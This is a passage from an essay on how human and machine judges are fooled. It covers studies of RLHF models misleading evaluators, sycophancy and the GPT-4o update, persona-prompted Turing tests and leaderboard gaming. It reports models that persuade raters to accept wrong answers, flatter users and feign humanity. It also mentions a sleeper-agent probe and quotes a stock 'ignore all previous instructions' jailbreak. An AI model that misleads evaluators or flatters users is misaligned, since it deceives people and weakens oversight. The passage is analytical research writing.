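Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the tests people would write. A simpler reading is that the model was rewarded for passing two easy tests, and people also write easy tests, so a program that handles easy inputs will pass both sets. The model need not have learned anything about evaluators, although the effect on them is the same.

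### A correct reward and a failed detector

To check whether the flawed reward caused the problem, Wen and colleagues trained the models again with a perfect one. They rewarded the question-answering model only for choosing the right answer, and the programming model only for passing all the tests. On 160 of the original 250 questions, correctness rose while human approval rose slightly or fell. False positives increased much less than before. The reward ignored the quality of the explanations, so the question-answering model's arguments were generally unconvincing, and evaluators tended to mark themselves unsure. An evaluator who saw only these arguments might have concluded that the more accurate model was worse.

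They also tried to detect the problem with a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. Earlier researchers had used a probe to catch a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger. That probe separated good programs from bad with a score of 99.3 per cent, where 50 is chance. On the preference-trained model, a similar probe did little better than guessing, even after Wen and colleagues tried to improve it. The earlier probe may have detected an internal mark left by training to sabotage, which a model that drifted into persuasive errors would lack.

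### Stories cut short

The models in this study were small and already old when it appeared. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found a more serious problem when they tried to build on the code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the question-answering model saw only the first 482 tokens of each story during training, about a tenth of the average story's length. When they asked GPT-4o whether the cut stories contained enough information to settle the question, it answered no for 86 to 88 per cent of them. The reward models never saw the story at all, only the question, the two options and the argument.

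A model in this position usually cannot find the right answer, and its reward model cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. With two options, accuracy was about 52 per cent before training and 50 per cent after, so the model was guessing throughout. It could raise its reward only by arguing better for its guesses. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code with the general reward, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

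They then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and the reward also rose. When they kept the new model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance and no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on the particular model or prompt as well as on the missing text.

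Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were part of the design, because real raters do not have time to check long documents. That partly justifies hiding the story from the reward model. Wen cited an earlier study whose human judges also lacked the full story, but Chandna and colleagues note that those judges had other help, including a tool that checked quotations. Raters' lack of time is no reason to hide the story from the model that had to answer, and a developer who noticed that it was hidden would normally treat it as a bug.

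The critique is limited too, because Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings, for lack of computing power, and did not repeat the human study. In the original run with a perfect reward, correctness on the passages rose, so the model must have had some useful information, perhaps from the minority of stories with enough text or from the wording of the options. The critique weakens the programming results less. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but they doubted that this explained most of the effect.

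The human results still hold as a finding about people. Paid, experienced readers with the passage open accepted about two-thirds of the trained model's wrong answers. The critique changes the explanation of how the model learned to write them. Papers such as *The Policy Cliff*, which calls the study a "powerful, real-world demonstration" of its own theory, treated the setup as ordinary preference training. It would be better described as training that made a model more persuasive when neither it nor its reward model could determine the truth. A similar model with access to the story learned to answer correctly. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

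### What raters' choices reward

Agreement can earn approval even when a rater could easily check the facts. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed that sycophancy was widespread in five assistants of the time. The assistants praised a poem or argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user mentioned a wrong answer as a guess, accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent. When the researchers replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

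To find out whether raters had encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public collection in which the AI company Anthropic had recorded crowdworkers' choices. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether an answer matched the user's views. A statistical model then predicted the rater's choice from these comparisons:

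$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ is the fitted weight of that feature. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the one in the Bradley–Terry formula, so the sum corresponds to the reward gap, broken down into named features. This simple model correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of held-out choices, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset.

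Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of a rater's choice, though not always the best. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chances. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six points, so an otherwise even contest became at most about 56 to 44. That preference is mild, but in the earlier worked example of how training amplifies a bias, a 56 per cent preference would raise false agreement from 30 to 53 per cent at $\beta = 4$.

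Sharma and colleagues also compared sycophantic answers directly with corrections. People usually preferred the corrections, but not always. Wen and colleagues point out that Sharma's team had instructed a model to write deceptive answers for this comparison, so the results show how well people resist deliberate persuasion, not what training produces unprompted. When Sharma's team optimized answers against the reward model used for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

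Raters may reward agreement because users are often right, which the 2023 analysis could not rule out. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, by researchers at Meta, separates the cases by first classifying the user's claim. A language model did the grading and matched human labels on about 92 per cent of test items. The researchers calculated how often raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one. This margin was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values.

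The collections differ most where agreement would be wrong. For moral or interpersonal claims that the grader classed as invalid, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. HH-RLHF, the collection that Sharma and colleagues studied, therefore rewards agreement with these claims only slightly, and much less than agreement with true factual claims (14.5 points). The margin also grew with the stakes in Chatbot Arena, from 7.8 points for trivial matters to 16.3 for serious ones, but shrank in HH-RLHF.

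The Meta researchers suggest that the raters' different roles may explain part of this. Chatbot Arena's voters are users choosing the answer they prefer, HH-RLHF's crowdworkers pretended to be users, and Community Alignment's raters had a task that drew attention to values. The collections also contain different questions, and nobody has given the same pairs of answers to all three groups, so the suggestion remains untested.

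### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model had been trained with rewards based partly on users' reactions. By Sunday the 27th the company knew something was wrong, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

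The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's description of the resulting model as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

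Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, an impression that was hard to quantify, though none of them flagged sycophancy as such. But automatic evaluations looked good, and the small number of users in a trial seemed to like the model. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process. It launched the model based on the users' approval, and later called this the wrong decision.

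It is not surprising that users liked the model. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarizes experiments in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. After talking to agreeable models, people also became more extreme and certain in their attitudes, and thought themselves more intelligent and empathetic. Users who feel this way are unlikely to click thumbs-down for flattery.

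The episode is the best evidence that approval from real users can push a widely used assistant towards sycophancy. It also fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that sycophancy grows when the person asking the question also rates the answer. But the cause is unclear, because OpenAI combined several changes, including some to memory and data freshness, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI also presented its explanation as an early assessment. Hutchens had the same difficulty explaining why HeX won, because it used five new tricks at once.

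Memory has since turned out to affect sycophancy more than OpenAI thought. The company had seen memory worsen it in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, the Meta researchers tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to tempt a model into agreeing, each tailored to an invented user. Putting that user's profile just before the message increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. An earlier conversation with a user also increased it, even when it came from a different invented user, while a long stretch of neutral analytical text reduced it slightly. Because the messages were designed to provoke inappropriate agreement, the figures do not show how often it happens in ordinary use. They do show that a model can become more agreeable without further training when it is told who is asking.

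The same researchers tested whether automated judges could have a similar effect to human ones. They searched 3,602 values for 20, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a language model judge favour agreement. Training a small model for 1,000 steps with these values emphasized produced 2.95 points more inappropriate agreement than training with them played down. Randomly chosen values sometimes increased such agreement and sometimes reduced it, so the problem lies in particular grading instructions rather than in automated judges generally.

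### What each kind of judge rewards

Contest judges and raters often reward opposite things. The contest evidence is weaker because it comes from small panels and authors' readings of transcripts.

| What the reply does | Judges asked "is it human?" | Raters asked "which is better?" |
|---|---|---|
| Goes along with the other person | Tended to rank compliant confederates below argumentative ones | Favour it mildly, by a margin that varies between collections |
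| Shows exact knowledge | One judge took a confederate for a computer because of it | Favour truthfulness, and can mistake invented figures for it |
| Contains a visible mistake | Could take typing errors as a sign of a person | Reject the answer if they find the mistake |
| Ignores the question | Sometimes excused it as wit, mood or illness | Have little reason to excuse it |

Most of the differences come from what the judges are asked to do. Judges trying to find a person among machines look for signs of a separate will, such as objecting, changing the subject or losing patience. When judges are choosing the better of two answers, they want help, so they treat a refusal to cooperate as a defect whoever it comes from. HeX's surly lines would have lost most comparisons on Chatbot Arena, and a flattering assistant would probably have reminded the 1996 judges of ELIZA.

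Turing's imagined witness feigned ignorance by making an arithmetic mistake, and HeX did so by answering a sum with a joke, because too much competence could give a machine away. With human raters as judges, Wen's trained models did the reverse, appearing more competent than they were. In each case, the system or its author moved towards the reply that the judge would expect from the kind of partner the judge hoped to identify.

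Both groups might nevertheless share two habits. The first is a liking for long replies, and the evidence that raters have it is fairly good. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists length hacking, in which verbose answers earn more reward than short correct ones, alongside sycophancy as a common failure of RLHF. Wen and colleagues cite an experiment by Singhal and colleagues in which a model trained on a reward model built from upvotes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange wrote longer answers of lower quality. They also cite Kabir and colleagues as evidence that people approve flawed answers when these are verbose. The reward model's bias toward length therefore seems to come at least partly from people.

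The only evidence that contest judges favored longer replies is Hutchens's impression from reading the transcripts. Judges and raters may also favor length for different reasons. Raters may take it as a sign of effort or thoroughness, whereas Hutchens was comparing long replies with the stock phrases of weak programs, so he may have been noticing that the longer ones were less often canned. But time is fixed in both settings. A long reply gives a contest judge fewer turns in which to set traps, and a rater with a three-minute limit has less time to check each claim in a long answer.

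The second candidate is a dislike of "I don't know". Whalen drew that lesson from his cleaner's defeat, but the cleaner had given three such answers in a row, and the judge may have been reacting to a program that had run out of lines. Saying it once doesn't make a person seem suspicious. *The Polite Liar* (2025) claims that raters penalize admissions of uncertainty and often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over a hedged, accurate one. But it relies on a 2020 study of summaries, a task in which a model rarely has to say that it doesn't know something. The study by Wen and colleagues doesn't settle the question either, because its question-answering model always had to pick one of two options.

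Even if raters do dislike the phrase "I don't know", they are often right to, because a correct answer is better than none. Problems arise when raters cannot check the answers. Suppose a model answers half of all questions confidently and gets 90 per cent of them right, and hedges on the other half and gets 50 per cent right. A rater who has noticed this pattern is right to trust confident answers more. If training then rewards a confident tone everywhere, the model stops hedging. It is still right 70 per cent of the time overall, but the rater can no longer tell which answers are 90 per cent likely to be right and which are only 50 per cent likely.

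## Persona prompts and public leaderboards

A developer can change how a language model behaves without further training by writing instructions that the model receives before a conversation starts. The developer can also let the public vote on several versions of a model and keep the one that does best. Both practices lie between the contests and preference training. Writing instructions resembles giving a contest bot a character. Public voting uses people's approval to choose among finished models, whereas preference training uses it to adjust one.

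### One person and one program

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran a humanness contest with 284 participants, of whom 126 were psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 were paid volunteers from the research website Prolific. Each judge saw a split screen with two conversations, one with another participant and one with a program, and had up to five minutes to decide which partner was the person. Participants spent four rounds as a judge and four as a confederate. They played 1,023 games with a median of eight messages each. The programs paused before replying, with longer pauses for longer messages, much as Garner's web interface had done in 2002.

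Other recent tests of language models gave the judge a single partner to classify as human or machine. Judges in that format can err by calling nearly everyone human, and they can compare the partner only with their own idea of a person. With two partners, exactly one of whom is human, guessing is right half the time. The two-partner format also avoids the problem of 1991, when a judge who rejected one confederate had to accept a program.

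Jones and Bergen chose the programs in an exploratory round with seven language models and five prompts. The best models were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, an openly available model from Meta. The best prompt was an instruction to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, they also ran both models with a minimal prompt, an instruction without a persona to convince the interrogator in a Turing test that the model was human. Both prompts also included the rules, recent news and local facts such as the students' current courses. The baselines were a copy of ELIZA and GPT-4o with the minimal prompt.

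The table gives the share of games in which the judge picked the program as the human.

| Program | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

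GPT-4.5 beat a real person in 36 per cent of games without the persona and 73 per cent with it, a change made only to the instructions. In the Bradley–Terry formula, that increase corresponds to a gap of about 1.6, roughly three times the gap of 0.5 in the earlier example of raters who lean towards agreement.

LLaMa's result is less clear. Jones and Bergen count a model as passing if its share is not significantly below 50 per cent, and they use ELIZA's poor result to show that the judges were not just guessing. But LLaMa's 45 per cent among undergraduates comes from 108 games, so its true share could be from about 36 to 55 per cent, and the undergraduates may have been slightly better than chance at spotting it.

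The score of the best of several candidates usually overstates how good it is, because part of its lead is luck. Jones and Bergen avoided this by running new games with the chosen models and prompt after preregistering their hypotheses, so luck in the exploratory round did not inflate the 73 per cent.

They later repeated the test with 205 Prolific participants, who played 396 games lasting the full fifteen minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Judges chose GPT-5 over the person in 59 per cent of games, LLaMa in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent. GPT-5's lead over the human confederates was only marginally significant. Prolific participants had chosen LLaMa in 65 per cent of the shorter games, so the extra time may have helped judges a little, but it did not make them reliable.

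### What the judges looked for

Judges mostly chatted, making small talk in 61 per cent of games and asking about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. Only 12 per cent of games included the kind of knowledge and reasoning questions that Turing had imagined. Many judges said they could just tell, but the most common reasons they gave for their verdicts were a partner's language, such as a typing error (27 per cent), and the flow of the conversation (23 per cent).

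Judges rarely used the most successful methods, which were typing something strange, such as nonsense words, and trying a "jailbreak", a message such as "ignore all previous instructions" meant to make a model drop its role. In 1991, Weintraub had named gibberish as the way to unmask his own program, and the contest's rules banned it. Jones and Bergen cannot say whether the odd messages exposed the models or whether skilful judges happened to send them. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Models are trained on a great deal of writing about experiences such as being in love, so they can easily imitate human answers about them.

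Verdicts also tended to be right when judges pointed to how directly a partner handled questions, or to something a partner did not know. Judging by knowledge in a similar way misled the judge who rejected Cynthia Clay in 1991, but it has become useful because language models can answer more questions than most people can. It also rewards models for giving less knowledgeable answers than they could.

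ELIZA's share looks surprisingly high compared with GPT-4o's. Some judges who chose ELIZA explained that it had been sarcastic, or that an AI would not be so rude. These comments are more direct evidence that rudeness seems human than Hutchens had, since he relied on his reading of old transcripts. They also suggest a reason that hardly applied in 1996, which is that many judges have now used polite assistants. Preference training has probably helped make politeness a sign of a machine, and playing an introverted character who uses slang hides that sign.

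Neither judges' knowledge of language models nor how often they used chatbots consistently predicted their accuracy. Undergraduates did somewhat better than the Prolific group with all but one method. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could use shared slang and knowledge of the campus, though most of them still picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a fellow student.

### Skill at deception

Rahimov and colleagues object that when a model uses invented backstories, slang and deliberate delays, the test measures how well a deception strategy works and reveals little about the model's own ability to talk like a person. They were criticizing tests with a single partner, including an earlier one by Jones and Bergen, but the objection applies to the new persona too. They also criticize an early version of the three-party test because conversations were short, participants swapped roles, and correct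 verdicts earned no bonus.

Jones partly accepts this criticism, calling the test "a game about lying for the models" in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. But in their paper, Jones and Bergen deny that the prompt undermines the result. They argue that every program needs instructions, and that ELIZA's replies also come from rules a person wrote. A language model with no prompt would fail for the trivial reason that it would admit to being an AI. Developers could also train the persona into a model instead of prompting for it.

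These replies show that a prompt is not cheating, but they leave open who worked out what would seem human. With the minimal prompt, the models knew their goal but usually lost. Bergen told UC San Diego that models can appear human-like but may be less able to "figure out what it would take". The researchers did that for them by trying five prompts and keeping the best, much as Hutchens made HeX bad-tempered after reading Platt's article. The model still contributed far more than HeX did. Jones and Bergen wrote no replies for it, and it had to stay in character whatever the judge said, for fifteen minutes in the later games.

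Jones and Bergen give another argument against the idea that the models won by simple tricks. Each game compares the program with a real person, so the program must seem more human than about half of the people it meets. They conclude that superficial features alone cannot make a program win, though they can make it lose.

A program can seem more human than a person because judges compare both partners with a mental picture of how people talk, and that picture can be wrong. Jones and Bergen give a similar explanation of how GPT-4.5 could outperform people. In their view, the test measures how well a partner matches the judge's expectations of humans and defies the judge's expectations of AI. They add that the confederates might have done as well as the model if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old. Rahimov and colleagues, who hold that no machine should beat people in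 a sound test, would take the 73 per cent as a sign of a faulty experiment. It can equally be read as a measure of how far the judges' picture of people differed from the students and volunteers they were talking to.

Rahimov and colleagues ran a small experiment that varied the format and the prompt separately. In the simple format, each judge had two minutes with one partner, always a program. In the enhanced format, each judge had five minutes with a person and a program side by side, and both the judge and that person earned a bonus if the judge was right. The persona prompt asked for occasional typing errors, self-corrections and hesitation. Weintraub had already simulated typing errors in 1991.

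| | Simple format | Enhanced format |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | Fooled 13 of 41 judges | Fooled 2 of 29 |
| Persona | Fooled 23 of 41 judges | Fooled 9 of 31 |

The persona seems to have helped in both formats, though it was less successful in the enhanced one. These results are weak evidence about GPT-4.5 because the experiment used Llama 3.2 1B, which has one billion parameters, about 1/400 as many as the LLaMa model that Jones and Bergen used. The enhanced format also changed the time limit, the payment and the comparison together, so it is unclear from this experiment which change helped the judges most.

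A prompt writer can choose which human a program imitates, and the same freedom let PARRY's failures pass for paranoia. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) removes that freedom by having a program imitate one particular person to judges who know them. The program drew on ten years of one researcher's private messages, and the judges were 20 of the researcher's friends and colleagues. In 13 of 20 rounds, the judge chose the researcher over the program. In 7 of 10 other rounds, the judge chose the program over a friend who was also imitating the researcher. With so few rounds, neither result differs significantly from chance.

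This game also protects the impostor. It gives players a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, partly to stop judges from asking questions that only the real person could answer. Without some such restriction, a judge could identify the impostor with one question about a birthday present.

### Votes between anonymous models

Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023, ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with a version of the Bradley–Terry formula. A model 100 points ahead of another should beat it about 64 per cent of the time. A high score brings publicity because journalists, companies and researchers have treated the ranking as a guide to which model is best.

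Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analyzed about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. They found that the site let some companies test several versions of a model under disguised names and publish the score of only one. In March 2025, shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, Meta had 27 private versions on the site and another 16 on a separate ranking for models that handle images. Google had 10 between January and March, and Singh and colleagues saw none from universities during that time.

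Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard. They began investigating after noticing that the site showed voters a Cohere model less often than rival models. Cohere therefore had an interest in the findings, although the team also included researchers from Princeton, Stanford and other institutions.

Testing many versions of a model and keeping one is best-of-N selection, which was discussed earlier for single answers. It raises the published score because the version kept may be better liked, lucky in the votes it received, or both. To isolate the luck, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

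A difference of 17 points between identical models is not unusual when each score has a margin of about 20 points either way. A company can exploit that margin. If it is a 95 per cent range, as is customary, the standard error is about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 21 points above their true level. That would correspond to only a 53 per cent chance of beating an equal opponent, but it could raise a model several places in a crowded part of the table.

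Companies would normally test versions that differ. Singh and colleagues tested two different candidates for the final version of a larger model. The candidates scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them, though some of that gap may also be luck. Their simulations suggest that testing more versions raises the best score further, but the size of the effect is unclear because they report a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another.

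Contest authors could not do this. Hutchens entered HeX once in 1996 and had to accept its rank. If he could have entered 27 versions, seen how the judges ranked them, and withdrawn 26 before anyone announced the results, the surviving version would have owed much of its rank to luck, because there were so few judges. Jones and Bergen did try several candidates, but they published scores from new games. New votes can likewise provide a fresh test of a model after it appears on a public leaderboard. As votes accumulate, the effect of luck should fade, while any real advantage with these voters remains.

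LMArena, the organization that runs the site, rejected the charge of unfairness in 2025. It said a company was not treated unfairly just because a rival chose to submit more models, and that it made no sense to show scores for models the public could not use. It was more receptive to criticism of how it chose which models to show voters, and said it would design a new method.

Hiding the losing versions creates the bias, though the argument about unreleased models has some merit, since most readers want to compare models they can use. LMArena could leave out the losing scores and still publish how many versions each company had tried, so readers could discount the winner's score. Singh and colleagues wanted stricter rules, including a ban on withdrawing scores and a public limit on private versions, for example three at a time. With three identical copies, the expected gain from luck would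 fall from about 21 points to about 9.

### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and advertised a second-place Arena score of 1417 for Maverick, one of the models. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the version it released. People who examined the experimental version's answers found many of them long-winded and full of emojis.

LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model for human preference. It changed its policies and published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons for others to inspect. It also added the released version of Maverick to the site, where it initially ranked about 32nd.

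The drop from second to about 32nd suggests how much tuning for the voters could raise a model's rank, although the two versions may have differed in other ways. The 27 private versions are weaker evidence because Singh and colleagues could not see their scores. They could show that Meta had the opportunity to choose the highest-scoring version, but not how much it gained by doing so.

The case combines both weaknesses that Weintraub used in 1991. The site's rules did not ensure that the ranked model was the one people could use, and voters seem to have liked the experimental version's style. Better voters might have corrected for the emojis, but they would still have been ranking a model that Meta had not released, whereas Weintraub entered the program he had come to demonstrate.

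### The voters' favourite questions

Companies can also study what voters ask, as Hutchens studied the judges' questions in old contest transcripts. A company that runs its own model for the site receives every question the site sends it, while a developer whose model someone else hosts can usually request only 20 per cent of that model's data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all questions. Private versions bring in more questions. Cohere's share rose from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent when it went from one version on the site to three.

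The questions are useful because many of them recur. Of the questions asked in December 2024, 7.3 per cent appeared again word for word in January, and 9 per cent appeared again in identical or very similar wording. The topics are also uneven. One released sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. A company preparing a general-purpose assistant might reasonably want it to handle both.

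To see how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter language model on the same amount of data, of which 0, 30 or 70 per cent came from the Arena. They compared the copies' answers with those of a Llama model on 500 difficult questions from the site, using GPT-4o as the judge. The copy with no Arena data won 23.5 per cent of the comparisons, the copy with 30 per cent won 42.7 per cent, and the copy with 70 per cent won 49.9 per cent. Their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, were 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 per cent.

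Singh and colleagues interpret this as a sign of overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of one test and gains little elsewhere. The large improvement on Arena questions and the flat scores on MMLU are consistent with overfitting, but they could also reflect a broader improvement. Arena questions are open-ended requests from real people, and practice on them might make a model better at answering such requests in general, which a multiple-choice test like MMLU would hardly detect. Testing the model on open-ended questions from other sources could distinguish these explanations. Because the judge was a language model, the result is only indirect evidence about human voters.

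Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, go further and suggest that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are "to typical users on typical queries". They argue that general machine intelligence is impossible and cite Singh and colleagues as part of their case against benchmarks. The cited work is mostly about faults in how the site ran its ranking, namely who could test models, withdraw scores and collect data. It does not show that voters usually prefer persuasive answers to correct ones.

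The Meta researchers' finding about Chatbot Arena's voters and invalid moral claims is better evidence for a narrower worry, that a company that keeps whichever version these voters like best may keep an overly agreeable one, even if nobody trained it on their votes.

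## What changes when judges are harder to fool

A rule or a judge could have stopped every exploit described so far. In 1995 the organisers of the Loebner Prize strengthened both. They dropped the set topics, so entrants could no longer choose an easy one such as "whimsical conversation", and they let judges ask the trick questions that the 1991 rules had banned. All the judges worked in the computer industry. Hutchens reports that the programs did considerably worse than in earlier years. According to the dictionary entry *Loebner Prize* (1996), simple grammatical mistakes or repetition exposed even the best programs almost immediately.

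Weintraub's PC Therapist still won. In a transcript that Hutchens prints, a judge asks the program who Muddy Waters is, meaning the blues singer. It replies that people who drink only water and walk everywhere will live much longer than they want to, presumably because it had a stored joke for the word "water". When the judge asks what that means, it offers a proverb about enduring what can't be cured. Later the judge mentions having no children and asks about the weather, and the program asks whether the judge has children, "to the best of your knowledge".

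A program this poor could win because some program had to win every year. Harsher judges could rate every program lower without changing the ranking. Nobody can say how much of the fall came from the open topics and how much from the judges, because the organisers changed both in the same year and Hutchens gives no scores.

The new conditions changed which tricks were worth writing. HeX's detector for sums and nonsense words would have been wasted effort under the 1991 rules.

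### One partner or two

Judges are also harder to fool when they see a person and a program side by side, as in Jones and Bergen's test, than when they see one partner at a time.

The difference is easy to calculate. Suppose each conversation leaves the judge with an impression of humanness, a number that varies along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Programs average 0 and people average $d$. When the judge compares one person with one program and picks the higher impression, the chance of being right is

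$$P(\text{right}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because the gap between two impressions varies more than a single impression does.

With $d = 1$, a generous judge who calls a partner human whenever the impression is above −0.5 will accept 93 per cent of the people and 69 per cent of the programs when seeing partners one at a time. When seeing them in pairs, the same judge picks the program only 24 per cent of the time, because the generosity applies equally to both partners and so doesn't affect the choice. The program would therefore easily clear the popular 30 per cent pass mark when judged alone but miss it when judged in pairs.

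In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text. It classified 77 per cent of single partners correctly, and it picked the right one of two 89 per cent of the time. If its mistakes on single partners had been evenly balanced between people and programs, the formula would predict about 86 per cent for pairs. The remaining gain of about three points may mean that its threshold suited these conversations badly.

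Comparison helps only while people seem more human to the judge than programs do. If programs seem more human, $d$ is negative and judges do worse than a coin toss. GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent of its games with its persona, which corresponds to a $d$ of about −0.9.

### A test in Finnish

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected Finns to be hard to fool. Language models have been trained on much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. Finns also use AI a great deal. In earlier research, even second-generation Finnish Somalis had found it hard to pass as majority Finns. Segersven and Henttonen therefore preregistered a prediction that judges would beat chance.

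In May 2026, 36 people completed their test, each acting as a judge in one game and as the hidden human in another. The judge sent a question to a person and to ChatGPT 5.2 and saw both answers together. The judge then picked which one they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. They repeated this at least three times before giving a final verdict. Games had no time limit and took between 30 and 100 minutes.

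Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen count this as a pass for the model because the judges did not beat chance by a statistically significant margin. That criterion is easier to meet in a small test. With 33 decided verdicts, the judges' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 34 to 69 per cent.

The judges' reasons are more informative. Segersven and Henttonen sorted all 178 intermediate judgments by the kind of evidence the judge relied on. They scored each kind by subtracting the number of wrong judgments from the number of right ones and dividing by the total, so 1 means the judgments were always right and −1 means they were always wrong.

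| What the judge relied on | Judgments | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Language, such as slang, grammar and typing errors | 58 | −0.35 |
| Signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes | 73 | 0.14 |
| Known habits and limits of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
| Physical surroundings and experience | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

Half of the judges started with language, which was the worst guide. In 23 judgments they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person, and they were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided 6 times. For example, a judge asked what advice the partners would give their ten-year-old selves. One suggested exercising earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The other said not to worry so much about what people think, and the judge chose that partner because the answer left out a comma and used a colloquial verb form. Language has consistently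 been the best way to catch people imitating members of another social group, so these judges were applying a method that works on human impostors.

To avoid writing the persona themselves, Segersven and Henttonen asked the model to write its own prompt from a description of the experiment. The model wrote that it should aim to seem ordinary rather than intelligent or helpful, forget details, sometimes be evasive, and avoid "continual friendly validation". It had listed habits of preference-trained assistants as things to hide. The researchers added one instruction, to match the length of the human's answer, which removed a cue that judges might have used.

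### AI systems as judges

Conversations can contain clues that human judges miss. Hager and colleagues gave AI systems 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's test and asked them which conversation in each pair had a human partner. Human judges had been right in 55 per cent of these pairs. GPTZero was right in 89 per cent, and the best language models in over 75 per cent. Smaller and older models did no better than chance.

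| Judge | All pairs | Program without a persona | Program with a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| Human judges | 55% | 69% | 40% |

The persona lowered the accuracy of the two language models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, by over 35 points each, a larger drop than it caused in people. GPTZero, which measures how statistically predictable the words are, did about as well with the persona as without. But its accuracy on ELIZA was only 59 per cent, because ELIZA's canned lines do not resemble the output of a language model. The two language models recognised ELIZA every time. The two kinds of judge therefore have different weaknesses, and an author who knew which kind was on the panel could exploit its weaknesses.

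The machine judges had two advantages. They were released later than the programs they judged, so they may have seen those programs' writing in training. They also read finished conversations, in which people had already done the questioning. Hager and colleagues withheld their detailed analysis of what gave programs away so that nobody could tune systems to it. But they published the conversations, which is roughly what Hutchens had when he started on HeX.

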